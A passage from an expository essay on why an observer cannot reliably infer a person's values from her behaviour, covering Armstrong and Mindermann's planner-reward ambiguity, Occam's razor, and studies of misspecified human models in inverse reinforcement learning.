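The tea drinker's choices are perfectly consistent with her being anti-rational. Anyone with experience of people will reject that explanation because of what they already believe about them.

Two ordinary psychological explanations of the same choice can also imply opposite rewards. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if he has four tens. That's unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. Perhaps she wants the money and infers from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win big, and infers from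 his confidence that he will win. For this hand, the two reward functions are negatives of each other, and Alice is rational in both cases. An observer could learn more by watching her play when she already knows Bob's cards, but would still need some assumption about how she acts on what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate pairs that fit a complete policy perfectly but give no insight. Suppose the tea drinker also burns her tongue every morning because she can't wait for the tea to cool.

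- In the pair (p_π, 0), she wants nothing and does everything by rote, including the burning.
- In the pair (p_g, R_π), the greedy planner p_g takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. The reward function R_π gives 1 point to whatever she does anyway and 0 to everything else. She therefore never makes a mistake, and burning her tongue is as much a success as choosing tea.
- In the pair (−p_g, −R_π), she takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function penalises exactly what she does. Her whole life is a failure by her own standards.

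One sensible account is that she likes tea, dislikes burns and is impatient. But every account has an opposite that fits her behaviour equally well. Define −p as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so the pair (−p, −R) predicts the same behaviour as (p, R). In the opposite account, she likes burns, dislikes tea and is bad at getting what she wants in exactly the way that makes her act as she does.

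What could this ignorance cost? Regret measures how much worse a policy does than the best available one, by the true reward function. With rewards between −1 and 1, an assistant's worst possible regret is 2 for each drink, from serving tea to someone who values it at −1 and coffee at 1. An assistant that always serves tea runs that risk. If it tosses a coin, this person gets 0 on average where she could have had 1, so the worst regret falls to 1. No other policy can get it any lower. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version from a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues:

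max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

For any policy π the assistant follows, some reward function makes the regret at least half of its maximum possible value.

This is a bound on the worst case, which may be very unlikely. To work out how likely, the observer needs a prior over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. Someone who thinks that only one person in a million is anti-rational about drinks will serve tea and almost always be right. But the one in a million is P(p), and watching the tea drinker can't provide it.

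### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't settle it

Scientists face a similar problem whenever they fit a theory to data, since infinitely many curves pass through any set of points. They usually deal with it by preferring simpler theories, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule fails here, even though the tea drinker who likes tea sounds simpler than the one who loves coffee and always thwarts herself.

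Complexity here is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Given a program for any compatible pair, one more line (apply the planner to the reward function) produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few extra lines also turn a program for the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. The degenerate pairs are therefore within a few lines of the simplest possible compatible pair. The mirror image of a sensible pair is also about as simple as the original, because it only adds a couple of minus signs.

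To show that the razor would pick a wrong pair, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible pair to be noticeably more complex than the degenerate ones. They conjecture that it is, because a sensible account has to contain so much detail. In one well-known experiment on anchoring, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for various goods. A full account of someone's values and errors must specify how strong this effect is for her and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and it must include the same kind of detail for every other bias in every situation. The degenerate pairs need none of this, since in each of them she either always succeeds or always fails. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have been trying to explain human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple recipe.

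Occam's razor doesn't seem to work with other measures of simplicity either. The degenerate pairs still count as simple when a program's running time is measured as well as its length. Requiring a simple planner doesn't exclude the greedy planner, nor does requiring a simple reward function exclude the empty one. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would allow mixtures of them, such as one that describes a woman as acting by rote on weekdays and greedily at weekends.

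### How well the argument holds up

Program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account of the tea drinker is the single character "0" and every other account takes millions of characters, and the razor would then select the sensible account. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, which can briefly express a few basic operations, such as flipping a sign or finding the option with the highest score. The restriction is mild, since any ordinary programming language meets this condition. A language that made the sensible account short would need a lot of human psychology built into it, which amounts to assuming the answer.

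They also use "reasonable" more loosely, to describe a pair that agrees with human judgements about rationality. They don't define this sense formally, because a formal definition would nearly solve the problem. Without one, the claim that reasonable pairs are complex can't be a theorem. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's informal version of the argument, also cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He finds the proof suggestive, but says it doesn't clearly extend to the techniques that machine learning uses to favour simple models.

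The most serious objection is that the sensible pair might be the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it is complicated, but so is the policy. If the tea drinker's brain contains something like goals and an imperfect process for pursuing them, the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour may well contain them too. The degenerate pairs would be slightly longer, because each would consist of this program plus a few lines of wrapping. A long history of failure is weak evidence against this, since physics is also unfinished and few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless there.

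Physicists explain events by combining laws with starting conditions. They could instead say that the universe began empty and that its only law is a list of everything that ever happens. This is a degenerate explanation of the same kind, and a few lines of code could produce it from any good theory. If arguments like Armstrong and Mindermann's worked, they would seem to show that we can't use simplicity to find the laws of nature.

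A defender can reply that a sensible pair yields both the person's behaviour and a huge table of where she goes wrong and by how much. Unless there is a simple way to compute that table from the behaviour alone, a program that yields both must be longer than one that yields only the behaviour. This reply has force, but it assumes a disputed point, that the shortest program for her behaviour does not already work by combining goals with flaws. If it does, the table adds almost nothing to the program's length. Nobody has shown whether it does.

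Even if the sensible pair is the simplest, its mirror image, with both signs reversed, is harder to rule out. A physics theory with two cancelling minus signs makes the same predictions as the original, so a physicist can use either. But an assistant acts on the reward function alone, without the second minus sign to cancel the first, so an assistant given the reversed function would serve coffee to someone who wants tea. Occam's razor is not a reliable way to choose the sign, because "minimise this cost" is as short as "maximise this reward". Google's route model is written in penalties, and it works because everyone involved knows that drivers are trying to avoid them.

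There's also a good chance that the shortest program for a human being won't have two parts. It may have dozens of unlabelled components, such as habits, fears, plans and reflexes. Somebody would still have to decide which components an assistant should serve and which it should help the person overcome. So Occam's razor may help identify a person's values more than Armstrong and Mindermann suggest, but it probably can't fully determine them.

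Even knowing exactly how an agent works may not be enough to determine what it values. Armstrong describes a machine whose complete program is to press one button over and over, and to switch to another button, or back again, whenever an outsider presses a special button. Perhaps the machine values pressing the original button, and the outsider is forcing it to do something else. Perhaps it always preferred the other button, and the outsider is freeing it from a duty it dislikes. Or perhaps the special button changes what it enjoys. Looking inside does help in the poker case, because a program that estimates the odds from the cards and calls when it expects to win is plainly trying to win money. But this works only if a variable with a name like "probability of winning" really stands for that, and the parts of a human brain have no such labels.

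### Normative assumptions

People can read each other's preferences, and they often agree. Theorem 1 applies to people as much as to machines, so they must be adding something to what they observe. Armstrong and Mindermann call these additions normative assumptions, which are premises about what counts as a person's value or mistake that observing behaviour cannot supply. They compare their result to David Hume's point that facts alone never imply what ought to be. They propose finding a small set of such assumptions and inferring the rest from the data.

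There is decent evidence about what people assume when they infer preferences from simple choices. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, asked 85 students to rank 47 choices. Forty-three of them ranked choices between bags of sweets by how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet, X. Taking a single X over a bag of four different sweets ranked as the strongest evidence. Jern and colleagues then generated a ranking with the Boltzmann rule and Bayes' rule, without fitting any parameters to the students' answers. It had a correlation of 0.98 with this group's average ranking. In a separate experiment, participants didn't expect choosers to pick the best option every time. So people seem to assume that others choose better options more often but not always, which is roughly the assumption built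 into many IRL programs.

The other 42 students in the study saw the same 47 choices with electric shocks in place of sweets, and ranked them quite differently. Someone who takes a bag with X and three other sweets may just want more sweets, but someone who accepts a set of four shocks probably finds all of them fairly tolerable. The students took sweets to be good and shocks to be bad, and Jern and colleagues had to build the same assumption into their model, with an average utility of 4 for a sweet and −4 for a shock. Because the choices were otherwise identical, the sign had to come from what the students and researchers already knew about people.

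*A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* (2025) reviews evidence that children recognise by about 18 months that other people's preferences can differ from their own. In experiments, preschoolers can infer that someone likes a toy if she picks it more often than chance would explain. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, found that a simple model from econometrics matches the inferences children make in such experiments.

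In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, adults saw a game show player make a single decision, either to split the money or to try to steal it. From that decision, they consistently inferred how much the player cared about money and about fairness, and what the player expected the opponent to do.

People also use evidence other than choices. Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024), in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, point out that a choice shows which option someone prefers but little about how strongly they prefer it, whereas a fast decision suggests a strong preference and a slow one suggests hesitation. Decision speed is useful extra data, but to read it this way, the observer has to make the further assumption about the planner that strong preferences make people decide faster.

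These experiments show that people agree, but not that their answers are correct. The choosers in the sweets and game-show studies were hypothetical, so there were no real preferences to check the answers against. Agreement was also weaker when the case was less familiar. The average correlation between a student's ranking and the group's was 0.90 for sweets and 0.76 for shocks.

The problem is worse for harder questions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which answer to a puzzle about gambles was rational. People disagreed, and some of them changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of questions can also change how people describe their own values. An assistant therefore can't simply adopt a person's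 own view of her mistakes, because that view can change and the assistant would first have to decide which version to adopt.

How much an assistant needs to assume depends on its task. If it assumes that people usually get what they want when the choice is simple and familiar, it can reject the hypothesis that the tea drinker is anti-rational, and serve tea. That assumption isn't enough to determine whether the commuter's car days were lapses.

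*Preferences as an instinctive stance*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, explains why gaps between inferred preferences and actual values don't close by themselves. The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that we attribute beliefs and goals to things in order to predict them, and a bad attribution made for that purpose eventually leads to a bad prediction. But when we want to learn what someone prefers so that we can satisfy it, an attribution can be badly wrong and still predict everything the person does.

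### Acting alike with different values

The problems described so far come from people's mistakes, but a milder form would remain even if nobody made any. For example, two perfectly rational donors, Clara and Dov, might each have to fund one of three projects. Clara thinks there is a correct answer about what matters, but she doesn't know it. She is 60% confident that only people count and 40% confident that wildlife counts most. Dov has no such doubts and cares about people and wildlife in the proportion 60 to 40.

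| Project | Value if only people count | Value if wildlife counts most | Weighted 60:40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital ward | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Wetland | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Public park | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Clara and Dov both fund the park. As long as Clara learns nothing new about what matters, they will keep making the same choices, a single utility function will fit them both perfectly, and an assistant can do right by both while treating them alike. The difference between them matters when the assistant knows more than Clara does. If it has a sound argument that only people count, it should steer her towards the hospital ward, which is worth 10 to her by the standard she is trying to find, but it should still help Dov fund the park.

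Observation can partly resolve this puzzle, unlike that of the planner and the reward. Clara would pay to find out what matters, because knowing would let her fund a project worth 10 instead of 7, while Dov would pay nothing. Christiano's lookup table would also show what each of them does after hearing the argument. They are indistinguishable only to someone who never sees them in a situation where either could learn more.

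Yet the table would show Clara changing her mind after some conversations with wise friends and some with skilled fundraisers, and it might show Dov doing the same. The observer needs another normative assumption to distinguish the conversations that taught them something about their values from those that merely persuaded them.

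## What goes wrong when the model of human error is wrong

An observer who assumes nothing about how a person errs learns nothing about her values. A false assumption can make the observer confident of something untrue, and more data may only increase that confidence.

Misspecification occurs when none of the behavioural models a program considers describes the true link between a person's values and her behaviour. If the models leave out a mistake she makes, the program must attribute the resulting behaviour to noise or to something she wanted.

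### Closed cafés, forgotten passwords and unseen peanuts

Someone walks to a café, not knowing that it has already closed. Steinhardt and Evans point out that an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that assumes she has full knowledge would infer that she wanted something else, such as a walk. An assistant that relied on this inference might suggest a longer route next time instead of telling her the opening hours.

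That error is fairly easy to repair by including people in the model who don't know the opening hours. Forgetting is harder to account for. If a person repeatedly forgets her passwords, a program that infers her goals from her key presses might conclude that she intends to keep resetting them. The usual models of people with limited information don't capture this well, because people forget some strings of characters and remember others.

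A single act can also have several explanations. Someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects. And if the program wrongly assumes that a person can do something, it may infer that she strongly values not doing it.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper buying peanuts. The shop has a cheap pack with dull wrapping and extra peanuts, and an expensive pack with flashy wrapping. She notices only the flashy one and buys it. A robot that assumes she compared the two infers that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

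Repeated purchases make this worse. Suppose the robot initially thinks it equally likely that she values the flashy pack one σ more than the cheap one or one σ less. Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability that she buys the flashy pack is 73% in the first case and 27% in the second. After one purchase, the robot is 73% sure that she prefers the flashy pack. After three it is 95% sure, and after five it is more than 99% sure. She has never compared the packs, so the robot should still be at 50%.

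Freedman and colleagues tested such mismatches with simulated people and robots, on small grids where some squares contained lava. The median regret was zero for every kind of mismatch, because the robot's best route usually stayed the same. But one kind had an average regret of 2.06, against 0.23 for the next worst, and a maximum of 24.7. In this kind, only the robot thought the best route was available, and the person also had routes that the robot hadn't considered. In one example, the person had two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. Of the routes the robot considered, this was the longest and had the most lava, so the robot inferred that the person liked long routes and lava.

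Some mismatches cancel out on average. If the person would pick the same route from either set of options, and each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse, the expected regret is exactly zero. Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming a large set of options. That advice can fail, as in the peanuts example, where the robot's error came from including an option that the shopper never considered.

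### Alice and the nine-day deadline

In the cases so far, the observer was wrong about what the person knew or could do. Steinhardt and Evans also work through a case where the observer is wrong about how the person weighs the future.

Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, which lowers her utility by 1, or relax, which leaves it unchanged. If she works, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. After the ninth day she can no longer earn the reward. A program tries to infer R from her choices. She relaxes for eight days and does the task on the ninth.

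A fully rational Alice would never behave like this. If R is well above 1, the task is worth doing, and since waiting only makes her worse off, she should do it on the first day. If R is below 1, she should never do it.

The program uses one of two models. In the "Optimal" model, Alice is rational apart from an unknown amount of Boltzmann noise. The "Possibly Discounting" model also allows for hyperbolic discounting of unknown strength. A hyperbolic discounter values a reward less the longer it is delayed, with the value falling steeply at first and then more gradually. In one common form, something d days away keeps 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k measures impatience.

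To see why such a person procrastinates, let R be 2.5, let k be 1, and let the reward arrive the day after she works. Leaving out the tiny penalty for lateness, her plans look like this on any day before the last:

| Plan | Value without discounting | Value with hyperbolic discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Work today | −1 + 2.5 = 1.5 | −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 |
| Work tomorrow | −1 + 2.5 = 1.5 | −1/2 + 2.5/3 ≈ 0.33 |
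| Never work | 0 | 0 |

Without discounting, the penalty for lateness makes working today better than working tomorrow, so Alice works today. With discounting, she plans to start tomorrow, and the next day she makes the same comparison again. This version of Alice doesn't foresee that she will keep putting the task off. She does it only on the ninth day, when she can no longer delay and 0.25 is better than nothing, even though the reward is worth two and a half times the effort to her.

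After Alice has relaxed for six days, the Optimal model assigns a very high probability to R being less than 1, which would mean that the task isn't worth the effort to her. The Possibly Discounting model never does, because discounting could also explain why she relaxed.

When Alice finally does the task, the Optimal model's average estimate of R jumps back to slightly above its value before the first day. Under the model's assumptions, a person whose choices had little noise would have done the task immediately or never, so it attributes the whole sequence to a lot of noise. Because very noisy choices carry little information about R, the model goes from a confident but wrong estimate back to roughly its initial uncertainty, just after Alice showed that she cared enough to do the work. A longer deadline would widen the gap between the models.

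After six days, an assistant that acted on the Optimal model might help Alice drop the task, while one that acted on the other model might offer to help her get started.

Evans had earlier worked on such models with Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman. Their 2016 paper, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, analysed IRL for people who discount roughly hyperbolically, as Skalse and Abate note.

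Most datasets don't cover even nine days of one person's life. Steinhardt and Evans expect short snapshots of many different people to be much more common, and these don't show whether two people are following different plans or are at different stages of the same one. Companies such as Google and Facebook hold long records of individuals, but these mostly cover what people do online. A student's record might show that she read course notes most days, but not that she passed the exam and then got an internship.

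### Which mistakes the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked exactly how far a person's behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the inference fails. They assume unlimited data, so the program finds a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour if its model were right. By their first standard, the inference succeeds if this function has the same optimal policies as the person's true reward function. Their second, stricter standard requires the two functions to rank all policies in the same order.

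By the first standard, a program that assumes the Boltzmann rule succeeds with anyone who takes every option at least occasionally and who satisfies this condition in every situation s:

argmax_a π(a | s) = argmax_a Q*(s, a)

The left side gives the options she chooses most often, and the right side gives the ones that are really best for her. Her errors needn't follow the Boltzmann formula. She can take the second-best option 5% of the time or 45%, for any reason, as long as she takes the best one more often.

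Alice fails this test on each of her first eight days, when she relaxes even though working is best. Under the formula, the program can treat an occasional mistake as noise, but if a mistake is what a person does most often in some situation, the program infers that she wants it.

| Behavioural model | Departures that leave the optimal policies right | Departures that leave the whole ranking right |
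|---|---|---|
| The person chooses optimally | None | None (the ranking can be wrong even if she does choose optimally) |
| Boltzmann rule | Any, provided that she takes every option sometimes and the best one most often | Only a wrong noise level |
| As random as possible while still earning a high reward | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

These results assume that the program has the correct discount rate for the person and the correct dynamics, meaning how the world responds to each action. If either is even slightly wrong, none of the three models can guarantee the right optimal policies. In 2023 Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would still give a nearly correct answer, but in their longer 2024 paper they found that it need not. They measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. However small the mistake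 about the discount rate or the dynamics, the models can't guarantee an error below 0.5, at which point the two functions have almost nothing in common.

Potential shaping, the shifting of reward from one step to the next, helps to explain this result. Suppose a program assumes that a person values a reward tomorrow at 0.95 of the same reward today, when the true figure is 0.9. A gain of 95 points on reaching some place and a loss of 100 points a day later cancel out at the assumed rate, so the program can add this pair to its reward function a thousand times without changing how well the function fits. At the person's real rate, each pair is worth 95 − 90 = 5 points, so a thousand of them are worth 5,000, which could outweigh everything she cares about. With a smaller error in the rate, it would take more pairs to do the same damage, but nothing in the data limits their number.

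A program with a sensible prior would probably avoid such a strange function. The theorem shows only that a good fit doesn't rule it out. Restricting the candidate functions can also help. Skalse and Abate point out that a wrong discount rate may do no harm if the program considers only functions that reward a single step.

In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate also consider small, arbitrary changes in behaviour, and find that neither the Boltzmann model nor the maximum-entropy one is robust to them. The proof relies on people who are almost indifferent to everything. If someone picks tea on 50.1% of days, a tiny disturbance can bring this down to 49.9% and reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate accept that few people are likely to be this indifferent.

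### When a better model gives a better answer

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had studied much the same question and reached a more hopeful conclusion, although their first theorem is as pessimistic as any result above. It covers tasks where actions vary continuously, such as turning a dial. For any assumed model, any set of observed actions and any margin of error, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that margin of the model in every situation and whose most likely actions are exactly those observed. Yet the squared error in the reward inferred for that person is more than half of the largest possible.

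Such a person must have a very unusual bias. In the paper's example, she chooses a number between 0 and 1, and the program observes a single choice. She behaves exactly as the model expects except when her true taste is for numbers very close to 0. She is then a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a number in a tiny range around the one observed. The range can be so narrow that she still almost never chooses a number in it, so her overall behaviour stays very close to the model. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because her biases would have to match the data that the program happened to collect.

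Their second theorem excludes people like this by requiring strong log-concavity. Roughly, as a reward goes up, an option that has become less attractive can't become more attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. If this holds for both the real person and the model, then

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

Here θ* stands for the numbers that define her true reward function, and θ̃ for the program's estimates of them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far her real choice probabilities, π*, are from the model's, π̃. The theorem averages it over the situations she actually gets into. The constant c measures how strongly the choice probabilities determine the reward. Halving the error in the behavioural model halves the limit on the squared error in the inferred reward.

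For example, suppose the train's true advantage for a commuter is 1 and σ is 1. The Boltzmann model predicts that she takes the train on 73% of mornings, but she chooses more consistently and takes it on 80%. The program infers an advantage of ln(0.80/0.20) ≈ 1.39, which is 0.39 too high. The divergence between the two sets of probabilities is only about 0.013. If the program considers advantages between −2 and 2, c is about 0.105, and the theorem limits the squared error to about 0.25. The error can therefore be at most about 0.5, and here it is 0.39.

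Hong and colleagues extend the result to people who misjudge the dynamics or discount the future too steeply. The limit is again proportional to the size of the mistake, but it can be too large to be useful. With five possible moves, rewards of up to 1, and discount rates of 0.95 and 0.9, their formula guarantees only that the divergence is at most 100, while the commuter's divergence was 0.013.

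Their experiments are more encouraging than this limit. In a simulated grid, simulated people could head past lava for a distant goal or settle for a nearer reward, with a 30% chance of moving in a direction they hadn't chosen. Some underestimated that chance, and others were short-sighted. The program had to infer how much the goal was worth, and small errors in its model of their behaviour led to small errors in its answer. The same was true in Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, where the program had to infer the position of the landing pad.

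To test this with real behaviour, the researchers had ten people play Lunar Lander and trained a single policy to imitate them. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then took a model of a near-optimal player and mixed in more and more of the trained policy. The inferred position improved as the model became more accurate. This is good evidence that not every small error in the model leads to the disasters described by the first theorem. But the researchers could move their model towards the truth only because they already had the policy it was meant to match. A psychologist refining a theory of procrastination has no such target, and may improve the theory in some situations while making it worse in others.

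The two groups of researchers seem to contradict each other most directly on the discount rate, where one group proves a limit on the error and the other proves that there is no useful limit. Both results are correct because the assumptions differ. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward function fits the behaviour best, which excludes the cancelling pairs of gains and losses. Strong log-concavity also excludes them, since it can't hold if two candidate reward functions lead to identical behaviour. In Hong and colleagues' experiments only one number was unknown, so such pairs could not occur.

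Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between the numbers that define the two reward functions, while Skalse and Abate use a measure tied to the regret that the wrong function could cause. By the first measure, a reward of 0.01 for tea is very close to a reward of −0.01, though an assistant would serve tea in one case and not in the other.

Which result matters more depends on how much the observer already knows. An engineer who knows that a pilot wants to land but not where the pad is can reasonably expect a better model of the pilot to give a better estimate of the pad's position. A program trying to learn what Alice wants from life has far more unknowns, and Skalse and Abate argue that real cases rarely have a unique best-fitting reward function.

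### Putting the biases into the model

The obvious remedy is to include people's biases in the model. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested how much this could help. They simulated people with various biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control over chance events. They used simulations because any way of measuring a real person's reward function to check the answer, including asking her, would rely on assumptions about her biases.

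When the program had a correct model of the bias, it could often infer the values of irrational people more easily than those of rational people. In randomly generated decision problems, every type of bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses improved the inference at some strength of the bias.

In one driving simulation, a car has to merge into traffic, and a program must work out which of four reward functions its driver has. The functions differ in how much she cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the other cars in all four cases, so watching her removes only about 0.3% of the program's initial uncertainty. A driver who plans three steps ahead does the same unless she cares a lot about speed, in which case she overtakes by going off the road. Watching her removes about half of the uncertainty.

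That advantage depends on including the bias in the model. When the program assumed ordinary Boltzmann noise instead, its conclusions were sometimes worse than the prior it started with. In one example, a short-sighted agent heads for a nearby reward because a more distant one lies beyond its planning horizon. The program assumes that the agent compared the two, and infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

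An approximate model of the bias was often enough. In many cases, a program that was given the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness helped, for example a steep discount rate for someone who actually looks only a few steps ahead. This fits the result for the Possibly Discounting model, which left open whether Alice discounted and how strongly. In the random problems, though, the program only had to choose among 64 candidate reward functions, so here too it had little chance of inferring the strange functions in Skalse and Abate's proofs.

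Someone still has to know which biases to include in the model. In a 2019 paper, *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather Than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to avoid this by having a program learn a person's biases from demonstrations across similar tasks. Hong and colleagues summarise the paper as concluding that this is difficult without prior knowledge. According to Chan and colleagues, the method had very limited benefit over assuming Boltzmann noise, which Shah and colleagues attributed to their neural network being more brittle than exact planning.

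Better networks might remove that obstacle, but the program would still need some normative assumptions to separate biases from values. Adding biases by hand requires similar assumptions. Calling Alice a hyperbolic discounter already assumes that her wish to have the paper written reflects her values better than her wish to relax today.

### People who are still learning what they like

These studies, from 2016 to 2024, mostly assume a person has a fixed way of choosing, however flawed. Two papers from 2026 relax different assumptions. Kim and colleagues replace the detailed model of errors with a declared limit on the errors' overall size. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, by Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, lets the person change as she finds out what she enjoys.

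Their example is a film service whose user tries a range of genres before she discovers she likes thrillers most. The service records what she watches but not how much she enjoys it. If it treats her early experiments as settled choices, it will infer that she likes genres she was only trying out.

What the service can learn depends on how she learns. Suppose first that she is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that her average regret per film shrinks towards zero as she watches more. The service can then do well by simply assuming that whatever she watched last is her favourite. In total, its recommendations will fall short of the best possible ones by at most 1 more than her own choices do. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to learn the rest of her reward function. For any method, there is a no-regret learner for whom the average error never shrinks. Once she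 watches only thrillers, her choices don't show whether she likes documentaries almost as much or finds them boring, so the service has no good way to choose a replacement if it loses its thrillers.

The guarantees are better if she keeps choosing by the Boltzmann rule while her own estimates of what she likes become accurate. Say she settles into watching thrillers 60% of the time, documentaries 30% and musicals 10%. Her reward from thrillers is then about 0.7 σ higher than from documentaries and about 1.8 σ higher than from musicals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the service can recover such gaps from simple averages of what she has watched, because her early experiments make up a shrinking share of the record. The service has to know how noisy her choices are to turn the averages into rewards.

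The model of error also has to be right about why she watches films she doesn't like best. If she watches documentaries because her sister picks the film on Sundays, inferring her taste from the averages will mistake her sister's taste for hers.

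## Why accurate prediction is weak evidence about values

Analysts usually test an inferred utility function by checking whether it predicts new choices. This catches many bad functions, but it usually counts every choice equally, although most choices reveal little about what a person values. The new choices also tend to come from the same circumstances as the old ones. For example, if a user's sister picks the film on Sundays and a film service attributes her taste to the user, the service will keep predicting Sunday's film correctly for as long as she picks it.

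### Ninety-nine days of dull work

Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. For example, Rosa might spend 99 days memorising street names, which she finds tedious, then sit an exam on day 100 and get her taxi licence.

One account of Rosa is that she enjoys memorising street names. It predicts that she will do so every day, which is right on 99 days out of 100. The true account is that she wants the licence. It would be right every day if it could also predict perfectly when she will be too tired to study, but in practice it may get some of these days wrong. If it gets two wrong, it scores 98%, even though it predicts the exam. An analyst who goes by accuracy alone will therefore choose the false account.

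Longer plans make this worse. The false account gives only one wrong prediction however long the plan is, so its error rate is 10% for a ten-day plan and 0.1% for a thousand-day plan. Each extra day is another chance for the true account to be wrong.

Scoring probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions doesn't necessarily help. The usual method adds up the logarithms of the probabilities an account assigned to what happened. If the false account assigns a 99% probability to memorising every day, its total is 99 × ln 0.99 + ln 0.01 ≈ −5.6, mostly because of exam day. If the true account assigns only 94% to what Rosa does each day, because it does not determine when she will rest, its total is 100 × ln 0.94 ≈ −6.2. A Bayesian analyst who began with even odds would then favour the false account by about 1.8 to 1.

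Now suppose that on day 50 the city offers a licence to anyone who passes a ten-minute eyesight test. The false account predicts that Rosa will keep memorising streets. The true account predicts that she will take the test and stop memorising, which she does. So the false account is wrong about her behaviour as well as her values, and an assistant that relied on it might turn down the eyesight test on her behalf and find her more streets to learn.

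Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward and focusing on getting those right. For Rosa, that means the prediction for day 100. But an analyst can't tell that day 100 matters more than day 50 unless he already suspects she is working towards something.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

The false account of Rosa rewards something she does only as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which this kind of error produces the worst possible outcome, even though rewarding the means might seem to encourage progress towards the goal.

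The example has three states, which a holiday can illustrate. An ordinary day is worth 0 to someone, a day of packing −1, and a day's holiday 20. Packing leads to the holiday, and the holiday leads back to ordinary life, where she waits 15 days on average for the next chance to pack. She can also stay at the packing stage as long as she likes. Suppose an assistant has learned her rewards correctly, except that it gives packing a reward of 2 instead of −1.

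| Plan | True average reward per day | Average reward according to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pack, go on holiday, return, repeat | 19/17 ≈ 1.1 | 22/17 ≈ 1.3 |
| Pack for ever | −1 | 2 |

The assistant keeps her packing for ever, and no plan could be worse for her.

Marklund and colleagues describe such errors with a formula. Let r be the true reward of a state and V its value, which includes whatever the person can expect to follow from it. (The value of Miriam's vaccination included the flu it prevented in the same way.) Apart from differences of scale, the learned reward is then

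r̂ = (1 − β) × r + β × V

where β is the degree to which it mixes up the two. In the holiday example, a β of about 13% is enough to keep her packing. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and the wait between visits long enough.

They also show how the mixing can arise. A common method learns rewards from people's choices between short clips of behaviour, on the assumption that people add up the rewards within each clip. But people may also consider where a clip ends. If they do, and each clip shows a single step, then with unlimited data the method learns V instead of r. The learned function predicts the exact probability of each of those choices, but an assistant that maximises it still keeps the traveller packing.

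The theorems about the worst outcome cover only this small example, and Marklund and colleagues doubt that real learned rewards fit the paper's formula exactly. They still expect similar problems wherever people can reach a goal only occasionally but can repeat an unpleasant means to it as often as they like.

### The nearest café and the quietest one

Leo goes out for coffee 100 times, setting out from different parts of town, and always picks the quietest café. On 95 of these trips, the quietest café is also the nearest. The hypothesis that he prefers the nearest café therefore predicts 95% of his choices, although he doesn't care about distance.

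An investor reads this analysis and opens a café on the ground floor of Leo's building, next to a bus garage, to be as near to him as possible. Whenever Leo leaves home, the new café is the nearest but never the quietest, so he walks past it. "Prefers the nearest" now predicts none of his choices on trips from home, though his taste hasn't changed.

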